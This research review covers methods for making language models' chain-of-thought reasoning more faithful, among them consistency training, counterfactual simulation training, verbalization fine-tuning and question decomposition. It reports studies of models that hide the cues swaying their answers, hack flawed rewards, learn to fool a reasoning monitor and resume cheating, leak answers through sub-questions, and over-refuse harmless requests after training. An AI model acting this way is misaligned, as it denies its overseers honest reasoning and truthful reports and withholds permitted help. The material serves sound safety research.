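Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, on 10,000 cued examples, half with reasoning and half with answers only. They added 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve its general abilities, and used GPT-4 to reword the cue in 64 ways. As a control, they trained the model on its own clean responses to clean prompts, to show how much of the effect comes from further training on its own text.

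The test used 600 questions from four datasets outside the training data, with a cue that always favoured a wrong option:

| | Original | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the suggested wrong answer | 35.5% | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Accuracy with the cue | 48.0% | 50.2% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy without the cue | 61.7% | 59.9% | 59.4% |

With no cue, the original model picked the same wrong options 12.5% of the time. After subtracting this baseline, Chua and colleagues report biased-answer rates of 23% before training, 16% with the control and 3% after BCT. The control accounts for about a third of the drop from 23% to 3%. BCT also reduced the effect of most of the eight cues not used in training, though generally by less.

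Most of the improvement did not require training on reasoning. Another version of the model was trained on cued prompts paired with answers only. When it later had to reason before answering, it gave the suggested answer 18.3% of the time, about 6 points above the no-cue rate. This would make sense if the cue often determines the answer and the reasoning then justifies it.

Biased reasoning is hardest to detect when it is coherent. In one example, a model is asked what is likely to produce stronger economic growth, and a cue favours "a falling stock of capital goods" over investment tax credits. In an incoherent response, the model concedes that a falling stock is unlikely to help but picks it anyway, whereas in a coherent one it argues that the fall may mean businesses are investing in newer technology.

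The researchers rated the coherence of such responses on MMLU without knowing which model had written them. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2% of all responses from the original model, 21.9% from the control and 15.1% from the model trained with BCT. The drop in the control was a little under half as large as the drop after BCT. Incoherent biased reasoning fell less, from 24.1% to 20.8%, so BCT also removed cases that a reader would not have caught. Some of the remaining cases are probably ordinary mistakes, since a model sometimes picks the suggested option by chance.

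BCT had one clear side effect. On tasks that require the model to follow misleading instructions, such as repeating a text with its errors intact, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. The model seems to have learned to disregard some user instructions it should have followed.

### Matching activations instead of text

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared BCT with a version that trains the model's hidden states. They first copied the hidden states from a clean prompt into a run on the cued prompt. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the suggested wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised this only to 65%.

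Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce such states itself. If h is a hidden state on the cued prompt and h₀ is the original model's state on the clean prompt, the loss is:

average of ‖h − h₀‖² over all layers and shared positions

The shared positions are those in the identical text at the end of both prompts. This text comes after the cue, so the cue can affect the model's activations there. The loss trains those activations to match what they would be without the cue. Training at every position made the model unstable. ACT uses no response text.

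The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer:

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy without a cue stayed within 2.5 points of the original in every case. The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. The researchers tested Gemini with its thinking mode off, so that result provides little evidence about long reasoning. Ordinary mistakes also count as failures in these scores, because the researchers didn't subtract how often a model picks the same option without a cue.

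The two methods differed more on jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. On one set of harmful requests, BCT cut the jailbreaks' success rate against Gemini from 68% to 3%, and ACT cut it to 52%. But after BCT, Gemini answered only 73% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98%.

### Weakening the cue without judging it

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the hidden states for the two prompts further apart while ACT brought them together, and concluded that the two methods lead to different solutions. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two versions, one that matches attention weights and one that matches activations inside each layer's feed-forward network. They found that ACT and both new versions worked through the same direction in the hidden states,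 while BCT used a different one.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, and found more similarity than Gautam and colleagues did. They examined a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, whereas resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had reduced the cue's effect, but the remaining effect still passed through the same heads. The findings are compatible, since Gautam and colleagues did not examine these heads.

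None of the four methods taught the models when to trust a cue. On questions that a model got wrong unaided, a cue towards the correct answer lost about as much influence as a cue towards another wrong answer. This happens because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring every cue. The training also worked much less well when the cue came after the answer options instead of before the question. The models answered without reasoning, so the experiment shows how the training changes a cue's influence on answers, but not how it affects explanations.

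The effect of self-training also differed between models. On the trained cue, the control achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in cue-following in Gemma-2-2B, but it made Llama-3.1-8B follow cues more. BCT results are therefore hard to interpret without this control.

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The methods usually suppressed cheating on tasks. Among models trained to agree with users, however, each method reduced the agreement in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often increased it. These models are artificial, but the results show that consistency training can make existing misbehavior more stable.

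BCT fine-tunes on a fixed set of responses, but on-policy distillation seems to work better for reasoning models. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested a form of it in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, using a frozen copy of the model that saw only the clean prompt as the teacher. Averaged over three reasoning models, the models gave the wrong answer suggested in the prompt 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT-style training and 8.1% after on-policy distillation. BCT-style training also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, compared with at most about 7 for on-policy distillation.

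### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Chua and colleagues manually checked answers that matched the trained cue. The reasoning mentioned the cue's influence in 4% of 84 answers before training and in none of 42 afterwards. If the true rate had stayed at 4%, a sample of 42 would still contain no mentions about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that BCT suppressed them.

Even so, the explanations probably became more accurate. Out of 100 questions with a wrong suggestion in the prompt, this cue accounted for about 23 answers before training and about 3 afterwards. Before training, the reasoning omitted the cue in about 22 of those 23 cases. Omitting a cue makes the reasoning incomplete only if the cue affected the answer. The usual cue score doesn't reflect this improvement because it is calculated only on answers that still follow the cue, and on those it fell from 4% to zero.

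For a model that often mentions the cues that influence it, this training could increase the number of hidden cases, where a cue changes the answer but goes unmentioned. Suppose a cue changes 20 answers in 100 and the model mentions it in 15 of them, which leaves 5 hidden cases. If training cuts the changed answers from 20 to 8 but also stops the model from mentioning the cue, the hidden cases rise to 8.

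BCT does create pressure against mentioning the cue, because its target texts come from prompts without one and so never mention it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with an argument for a wrong answer as the trained cue. They looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the cued option, and found that BCT substantially reduced mentions of the cue, while a control trained on clean prompts mentioned it about as often as the original model.

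Some of those switches happened by chance, because the test questions were very difficult and each model answered only once per prompt. If BCT removes most of the real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and in those cases the cue had no influence for the model to mention. That explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B less well, because on cues it wasn't trained on, it switched about as often as before on average but mentioned the cues less.

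Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, rewards only how often the model gives the cued answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, and let T be 1 if a response gives the cued answer and 0 if not. The reward is:

−(p − p₀) × (T − p)

With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that gives the cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. The formula does not include the reasoning, so a response that discusses the cue and then rejects it earns the full reward. On the trained cue, training with this reward reduced biased answers less than BCT did, but it mostly preserved mentions of the cue, except in GPT-OSS-20B, which mentioned it less often. Rewarding only the answer can still discourage mentions if most responses that discuss the cue also follow it.

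Influences that nobody trained on can remain hidden under either method. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers varied slightly more after BCT than before. Readers cannot tell from the reasoning which influences the developers removed and which they never considered, but a model that had learned to report influences might also reveal some that nobody had anticipated. BCT also requires a version of the prompt without the influence, which developers cannot always write. For example, the order of the answer options can sway a model, but every list of options has some order.

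## Experiments that train the reasoning to disclose what changed the answer

Disclosure training teaches a model to report in its reasoning when a cue has changed its answer, whereas consistency training tries to prevent the change. For example, if a professor's guess in the prompt moves the answer from $12 to $15, the reasoning should attribute the change to that guess. Researchers can check this by removing the guess and running the model again, without knowing the correct answer or how the model works internally.

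### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the simulator test into a training method. Suppose Jessie's problem has two options, A) 12 and B) 15, and the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) works as follows:

1. The researchers pair this prompt with a counterfactual version, here the same problem without the professor.
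2. The model answers both. Say it picks B with the professor and A without.
3. A simulator reads the first prompt with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the second prompt.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence openly. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Fine-tuning makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

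The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. In the example, reasoning that says Jessie spent 5 dollars and has 15 left leads the simulator to wrongly predict B again. A rewritten version might calculate 12 dollars, note that the professor favours B, and defer to the professor, which would let the simulator predict A. Falsely crediting the professor also fails, because it misleads the simulator when the model would have picked B anyway.

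A second simulator sees the model's answer but not its reasoning. When the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one, the example gets a weight R of 5. Let p⁺ be the probability of the successful reasoning and its answer, and p⁻ that of the failed reasoning and its answer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, the loss is:

−R × ln p⁺ − 0.4 × R × ln(1 − p⁻)

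The second term of the loss may have little effect. A 150-word passage has a probability close to zero even if the model gives each word a high probability, so ln(1 − p⁻) is also close to zero. The term matters only if the software applies it word by word. In early tests, changing its weight from 0.1 to 1 made little difference. The full loss worked better than plain fine-tuning on successful reasoning, but plain fine-tuning left out both the weights R and the failed examples, so the improvement may not come from the second term.

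The weights also affect how often the model follows cues. The second simulator rarely guesses that a cue changed the answer, so the model followed the cue in most of the heavily weighted examples. The loss reinforces the answer in those examples together with the disclosure. Hase and Potts report that a weight above 5 can make the model follow cues more often. At a weight of 5, the rate stayed roughly constant in sufficiently large models.

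### Monitor G-mean

When the prompt contains a cue, the simulator acts as a monitor that has to detect whether the cue changed the answer. Its recall is the share of changed answers that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of unchanged answers that it wrongly flags. Accuracy would be a poor score here. If cues change 16% of answers, a monitor that never flags anything is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean, or G-mean:

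G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

The G-mean is zero for a monitor that flags nothing or flags everything. On SNLI, the sentence pairs that e-SNLI is built on, CST raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept the false-positive rate below 3%. If the false-positive rate were exactly 3% both before and after training, the G-mean would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97) ≈ 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92.

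For gpt-oss-120b, the reported gains in G-mean ranged from 31 to 48 points across four datasets: SNLI, two sets of ethical questions and a set of legal exam questions. The SNLI recall figures imply a larger gain of about 58 points, probably because they come from a different run or were averaged differently. The monitor that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gains came from the reasoning. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

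One question asks whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user suggests that she wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but justified its answer only by saying that the act was minor. After training, it called the act inconsiderate, wrote that it would answer "yes, it was wrong", and then said it would change its answer to match the user's view.

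The datasets all had two options per question, which makes the simulator's task easier. If the reasoning states that the cue decided the answer, the only answer the model could have given without the cue is the other option. With four options, the reasoning would also have to show which of the other three the model would have chosen.

### General changes to the question

In another version of CST, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The researchers kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed, so that the simulator had to rely on the reasoning. Simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

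Even this gain came only partly from the reasoning. The simulator's advantage from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on one of the ethics sets. On the other ethics set and the legal questions, the simulator without the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. Across these four datasets and the four cue experiments, the reasoning itself accounts for the improvement in six of eight cases. On MMLU, general changes to the question brought no improvement.

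This may be hard for the model because it writes its reasoning before seeing how the question will change. Hase and Potts tested a similar situation by moving the cue to the second prompt. The model learned to describe how it would react to a cue it had not yet seen, but it had to guess which of six cues to discuss. If the question could change in any way, there would be far more possibilities to guess from.

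Training can also make a model more predictable by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can, but then denies that penguins can fly. They had GPT-4 write follow-up questions to such explanations, had Claude 2 answer them consistently with the explanations, and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the results. On the four datasets used for training, the share of the model's answers that matched a simulator's prediction rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.8%.

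In one of the paper's examples, about the release dates of two films, the explanation stayed the same but its consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because the model now answered the related questions differently. Answers that are consistent with a wrong explanation can also be wrong, and the paper's example of a consistent answer is that penguins can fly. When Llama-2 produced its own training data for StrategyQA, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%. CST has less of this problem, since the simulator has to predict the model's actual answers.

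### Prompting and the cost of rewriting

Prompting a model for honest reasoning works much less well than training for it. Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B-A22B four instructions, such as to explain its reasoning exhaustively or to meet Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. The most effective instruction described the simulator test and raised the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. The model could therefore detect some of the cues' influence without training. Because gpt-oss-120b largely doesn't follow instructions about its reasoning style, they raised its reasoning effort setting instead, which had little effect.

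Rewriting also made training much faster. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% on MMLU in two hours. Pure reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per question, took more than ten hours. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 to 187 words, whereas rewriting left it at 133. The comparison seems fair, because the researchers used the simulator setting that suited reinforcement learning best.

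Rewriting is easy when the researchers know what is missing from the reasoning. It succeeded almost every time with cues but at most 70% to 80% of the time with general changes to the question, so for those the researchers also sampled 16 attempts per question. The rewritten text correctly reports that the cue changed the answer, but the rewriting model had no information about how, so it generated a plausible account in which the original model first reaches one answer and then defers to the cue.

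### Verbalization fine-tuning

CST tests a model whose rewards do not encourage it to follow cues. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which later training rewards the model for cheating. The paper's method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), first trains the model to disclose what it does.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer MMLU questions with and without two cues. One cue put a black square next to a wrong option, and the other made the model commit to a wrong answer before it reasoned. When a cue switched the answer and the reasoning did not say so, Claude Sonnet 4 lightly edited the model's reasoning from the prompt without the cue, so that it attributed the answer to the cue and ended in the cued answer. When the answer had not switched, the researchers used the reasoning from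 the prompt without the cue unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model on these texts.

Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the prompts, one of seven cues pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward for giving that answer. The researchers measured undetected cheating as:

share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

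They compared VFT with no preparation and with BCT, the consistency training that teaches a model to ignore cues:

| Preparation | Disclosure before reinforcement learning | Disclosure afterwards | Undetected cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| BCT | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

These figures are averages for the five cues that appeared only in the reinforcement learning stage. All three models ended up following the cue more than 99% of the time, so VFT made the cheating visible but did not reduce it.

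Before reinforcement learning, BCT looked like the best method, with undetected cheating in only 2.5% of answers, compared with 6% for VFT and 9% for no preparation. But during reinforcement learning, the BCT model quickly learned to follow cues again because doing so earned the flawed reward. A model trained with VFT can earn the same reward while still disclosing that it followed the cues.

The flawed reward depended only on the answer, yet disclosure more than doubled while it was in use, probably because reasoning that names the cued option usually ends in that option and so earns the reward more often. If so, the disclosure had become part of how the model reached its answer, although Turpin and colleagues did not edit the disclosures to test this.

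The disclosures also became less informative. After VFT, most named both the cued answer and the answer the analysis supported, but after reinforcement learning, most said only that there was a hint, which does not help a reader predict what the model would have answered without it. The model also began to claim influence almost every time. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of uninfluenced answers for which the model correctly makes no claim of influence. It rose from 68% to 77% partway through reinforcement learning and then fell to 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Constant claims of influence are nearly always true in an experiment where the model follows every cue, but in ordinary use they would cause many false alarms.

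Turpin and colleagues also warn that VFT could encourage cheating on harder tasks. Their cues were so simple that the model could exploit them without reasoning. When cheating requires a plan, a model that has learned to write about exploits might find ones it would otherwise miss.

Hase and Potts report that, in a direct comparison on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and VFT raised it by 5. The test favours CST because CST trains the model on the simulator that produces the score, whereas VFT selects its examples with a judge that looks for mentions of the cue. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, which VFT was designed for.

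### Reward models that see only the text

Ordinary preference training can discourage disclosure. Developers often use a reward model, which scores responses as a human rater might, based only on the text of the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tests prompts that contain information the model is not supposed to use. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems with prompts that included the solution and an instruction not to consult it. The reward model gave correct answers lower scores if the reasoning acknowledged using the solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this preference for plausible over faithful explanations "faithfulness bias".

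Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% but lowered the share of responses that acknowledged the solution in the prompt from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of the rise in accuracy probably didn't come from extra cheating, because the accuracy advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points.

The second task gives clearer evidence. The model was told to avoid stereotypes and chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's profession. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotyped answer only when the prompt named the profession, and the explanation did not acknowledge the stereotype. Preference training with one reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%, but with another reward model the share was 13.2%.

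The remedy is to run the model again without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, a program adds a sentence to the response saying that the model used that information, before the reward model scores it. With the reward model that had caused the problem, this cut unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task to 10.7%. On the algebra task, it left them at 28.3%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary preference training. A stricter version, which adds the sentence only when the model was right with the solution and wrong without it, reduced them to 23.6%.

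Because of the added sentence, the reward model reads an admission whether or not the model makes one itself, so the model no longer gains anything by staying silent and gains nothing by being open. The method therefore mainly penalizes use of the forbidden information. Acknowledgments became more common in most comparisons, but some of the improvement probably reflects less cheating rather than more honesty about it.

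### Honest reporting and causal dependence

A disclosure can be true even when the answer does not depend on it. This is clearest when the explanation comes after the answer, as it does in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, by Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026). They inserted a random word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit. They then gave the model the question and its own answer in a new context and had it write an explanation. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

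They scored the results by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, a measure that *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) had introduced. Suppose insertions change 50 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention the insertion in 40 of those 50 cases and in 8 of the other 50. The correlation is then 0.64. Explanations that always mention the insertion, or never do, score no better than chance.

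After training on random words, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.54 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.40 on test questions from the training datasets. After training on users' opinions, they scored 0.66 and 0.61. The second pair needs checking because the paper gives the same values, to three decimal places, for a separate experiment in which fine-tuned models only had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. According to Cheah and colleagues, those models learned to detect the influence but still did not mention it when explaining an answer.

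It is also unclear which model the explanations describe. Before training began, the researchers recorded whether each insertion changed the answer, and they did not update these records as the model changed. The paper says in one place that the final test uses the trained model's answers and in another that it uses the original model's. If it uses the original model's, a high score shows only that the trained model can identify what influenced the original model.

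The model wrote these explanations after answering, so they cannot have caused the answers. In CST, the reasoning comes first and could affect the answer, but the simulator's score doesn't measure whether it does. To test this on the doughnut question, researchers could delete the sentence in which the model defers to the user and check whether the answer switches back to "yes". In other cases, the answer does depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning omits the cue.

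An experiment by Jia and colleagues also ranked two models differently on disclosure and on one measure of dependence. It used GPQA science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to judging models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked the answer from reading the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities shifted less. They attribute this to a flaw in the masking measure, because a measure based on gradients ranked the models the other way round. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B reported the hint honestly but could have followed it without the written report. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

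Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning does not necessarily make it report its reasons honestly. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested such a reward on a model that can either act or abstain. The reward improved neither the model's dependence on its reasoning nor the agreement between its stated reasons and its decisions. According to the paper, disturbing the reasoning changes the answer mostly because the model relies on some reasoning text being there, whatever it contains. A model can therefore earn the reward without using the content of its reasoning. Results varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

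### When rewarding the text makes it less informative

Earlier studies found that a model trained to satisfy a monitor can keep cheating while its reasoning stops showing it. Anwar and colleagues tested when this happens by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the reward. Each task had a loophole. In a programming task, the model could write code that passed only the tests it had seen. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In a Lean translation task, a meaningless statement passed as long as it compiled. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, either rewarding the task alone or adding a reward when a monitor that read the reasoning concluded that the model was not cheating.

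The monitor became much less accurate on mathematics and Lean even when only the task was rewarded. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Reasoning can thus become less informative even when its text isn't rewarded. Adding the monitor reward made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

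On a scale from 0 to 4, a judging model rated how fully each text explained the answer. The monitor reward raised this rating from 0.8 to 1.7 on programming and from 2.1 to 3.3 on mathematics, although the monitor was detecting less of the cheating. Readability ratings stayed close to 4. Detailed and readable reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model is disclosing its shortcuts.

When Anwar and colleagues added their mutual-information score to the other two rewards, the monitor stayed accurate. The model stopped cheating on programming, never started cheating on mathematics and cheated less on Lean. On programming and mathematics, the monitor was about as accurate as it was with a reference method that rewards the reasoning whenever the monitor's verdict is correct. The experiments do not show how often such problems arise in ordinary training, because the researchers first fine-tuned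 the programming model on examples of cheating and hinted at the loophole in the mathematics prompts.

The results suggest that optimizing the reasoning text is most dangerous when the reward depends on a favourable verdict, because the model can then increase its reward by hiding what it did. The reward models that Ferreira and colleagues studied create the same incentive. CST instead rewards correct predictions about the model's behaviour, so a model that hides an influential cue usually loses the reward.

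Rewarding accurate disclosure of one influence can make an explanation less informative about others. In the experiments of Cheah and colleagues, explanations became shorter after training, especially when they did not mention the insertion. The reward covered only the insertion, so leaving out other reasons did not lower it.

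## Training models that split questions into sub-questions

In the methods described so far, the model that writes the reasoning has the whole prompt in its context at every step, so a cue in the prompt can influence any step. Factored decomposition limits this influence by splitting the question into sub-questions and answering each one in a separate context that does not contain the original question.

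Suppose Jessie's problem comes with a remark that a professor thinks she has 15 dollars left. A decomposer reads all of this and writes two sub-questions:

1. How much do four packs of crayons cost at 2 dollars each?
2. How much is left of 20 dollars after spending [answer 1]?

A second model, the answerer, receives only the first sub-question and returns 8. The decomposer puts the 8 into the second sub-question, and a fresh copy of the answerer, which receives only that sub-question, returns 12. A final step, recomposition, turns the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.

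Neither copy of the answerer has read the professor's remark, so the remark cannot bias the arithmetic. It can still affect the answer if the decomposer writes sub-questions that lead to 15, or if the recomposition step can read the prompt and disregards the 12.

### Results without training

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this structure by prompting alone. One assistant model, built on the same base as the now very old Claude 1.3, did all three jobs. They compared it with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes sub-questions and sub-answers in a single context, with the question in view. The test used 300 questions from each of four datasets:

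| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The truncation score is roughly the average percentage of answers that differ from the final one when the reasoning stops early. The model scored 79.7% without reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy that chain of thought added.

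Most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes came from writing sub-questions, which raised the figure from 9.6% to 28.7% even in a single context. Separating the contexts added only 5 points. Separation had a larger effect in the tests that truncated the reasoning or suggested a wrong answer. With the suggestion in the prompt, accuracy would be about 73% for factored decomposition and 65% for chain of thought, whereas chain of thought is more accurate without it. The methods showed no clear difference in response to another cue, example questions whose answer was always "A".

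The model could still read the original question during recomposition, so it could answer directly instead of relying on the sub-answers. Some sub-questions also made no sense without their context, and some sets of sub-answers supported more than one option. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know how further training would affect the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. They suggested that training a model to answer through decomposition might improve both.

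### A reward that keeps the contexts separate

The obvious reward for a decomposer is whether the final answer is correct. To keep the contexts separate during training, a developer could divide the work as follows:

| Part | What it reads | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | the whole prompt and earlier sub-answers | yes |
| Answerer | one sub-question | no |
| Recomposer | sub-questions and sub-answers | no |
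| Checking program | the final answer and the correct one | no |

The program computes the reward after recomposition and uses it to update only the decomposer. If the two sub-questions about Jessie lead to 12 in nine runs out of ten, their average reward is 0.9. A sub-question such as "How much does she have left?" gets almost no reward, because the answerer has no information about who "she" is. The reward therefore also trains the decomposer to write sub-questions that make sense on their own.

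Freezing the other models matters because if a recomposer that could read the question were also trained, the system could earn more reward by getting better at answering directly. Training the answerer along with the decomposer could also lead the two models to develop a private code.

A recomposer without access to the original question may lack the information it needs to combine the sub-answers. One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the sub-answers are 1996 and 2004. The decomposer could add a last sub-question, "Is 1996 earlier than 2004?", and the system could return the answer to that sub-question without using a recomposer.

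### An answer hidden in a sub-question

A decomposer that can solve Jessie's problem by itself could write a single sub-question: "Jessie has 12 dollars left after buying crayons. How many dollars does she have left?" The answerer returns 12 and the decomposer earns the full reward. The contexts stayed separate, but the answerer did no reasoning. A test that changes the sub-answer would not reveal this, just as it would not for reasoning that only states the answer.

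The reward can favour such sub-questions. If the answerer gets each of two honest sub-questions right 90% of the time, it gets both right 81% of the time. If it correctly copies a number stated in a leading sub-question 99% of the time, the leading sub-question earns more reward. If the professor is usually right, the decomposer can also earn reward by passing on the professor's number.

In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write sub-questions that help another model solve mathematics problems. They rewarded it when its output had the right format and the other model solved the problem in at least one of several attempts. For comparison, they trained a version without the format requirement and rewarded success on a single attempt. One problem describes a class of 50 students,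 of whom 28 belong to a mathematics club, 21 to a science club and 6 to neither. The comparison model wrote a complete solution instead of a sub-question, ending with the statement that 5 students belong to both.

For the same problem, the full method produced vague sub-questions, such as how to apply set theory to "the given information". These don't reveal the answer, but a model shown only the sub-question could not answer it, because it would not have that information. In this experiment, the solving model always saw the original question too. Chen and colleagues also searched the full method's sub-questions for phrases such as "Answer:" and "Answer is" and found none. This is weak evidence against leaks, since the complete solution above contains neither phrase.

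Sub-questions can also leak intermediate results. *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) includes a training example about 15 boots, of which 3 belong to Jake. One sub-question concerns the probability of choosing "one of the 12 boots not owned by Jake", although no earlier sub-question called for subtracting 3 from 15. The model that wrote these sub-questions had been given the worked solution.

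### Possible remedies

A frozen answerer can still copy a number, and a decomposer can learn to exploit its quirks. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) trains a decomposer for short programs. In one example, the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The decomposer proposes an intermediate list, [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and a frozen model writes the operation that connects the starting list to it, which is subtracting 2. The frozen model works in a separate context and is given only those two lists, not the final target. The reward is the log-probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct operation.

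Zenkner and colleagues also trained the decomposer to imitate reference solutions. When they trained it with the reward alone, it produced meaningless intermediate lists that the frozen model could still use on the training data. This version solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks, though they ran it only once. Trained with both imitation and the reward, the decomposer solved more tasks than one trained by imitation alone, but its steps matched the reference steps less often. The reward thus favours steps that suit the frozen model, which may not be the steps a human reader would find clearest.

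A weaker answerer needs simpler sub-questions, which might produce more detailed reasoning. But leaking the answer also improves accuracy more when the answerer is weak. An answerer that gets each honest sub-question right 99% of the time solves Jessie's two steps in 98% of runs, so a leading sub-question adds only about one point of accuracy. With the 90% answerer, it adds 18 points. A weak model may be more useful for detecting leaks. If a model that cannot subtract still returns 12, the wording probably gave the answer away.

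A weaker decomposer looks more promising, because a model that cannot solve the problem has no reliable answer to leak. Wu, Bai and colleagues (*Divide-or-Conquer?*, 2024) used Vicuna-13B, which solved 9% of GSM8K problems in a single stage and 29% with its own sub-questions. After they fine-tuned it on sub-questions from GPT-3.5, its sub-questions let GPT-3.5 solve 67%. So a model can learn to split problems that it usually cannot solve. The protection against leaked answers disappears once the decomposer can solve the training problems.

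**Penalties for leading sub-questions.** A reward could subtract what a reader can already infer from the sub-questions (S) before seeing the sub-answers (B):

reward = ln p(A | S, B) − ln p(A | S)

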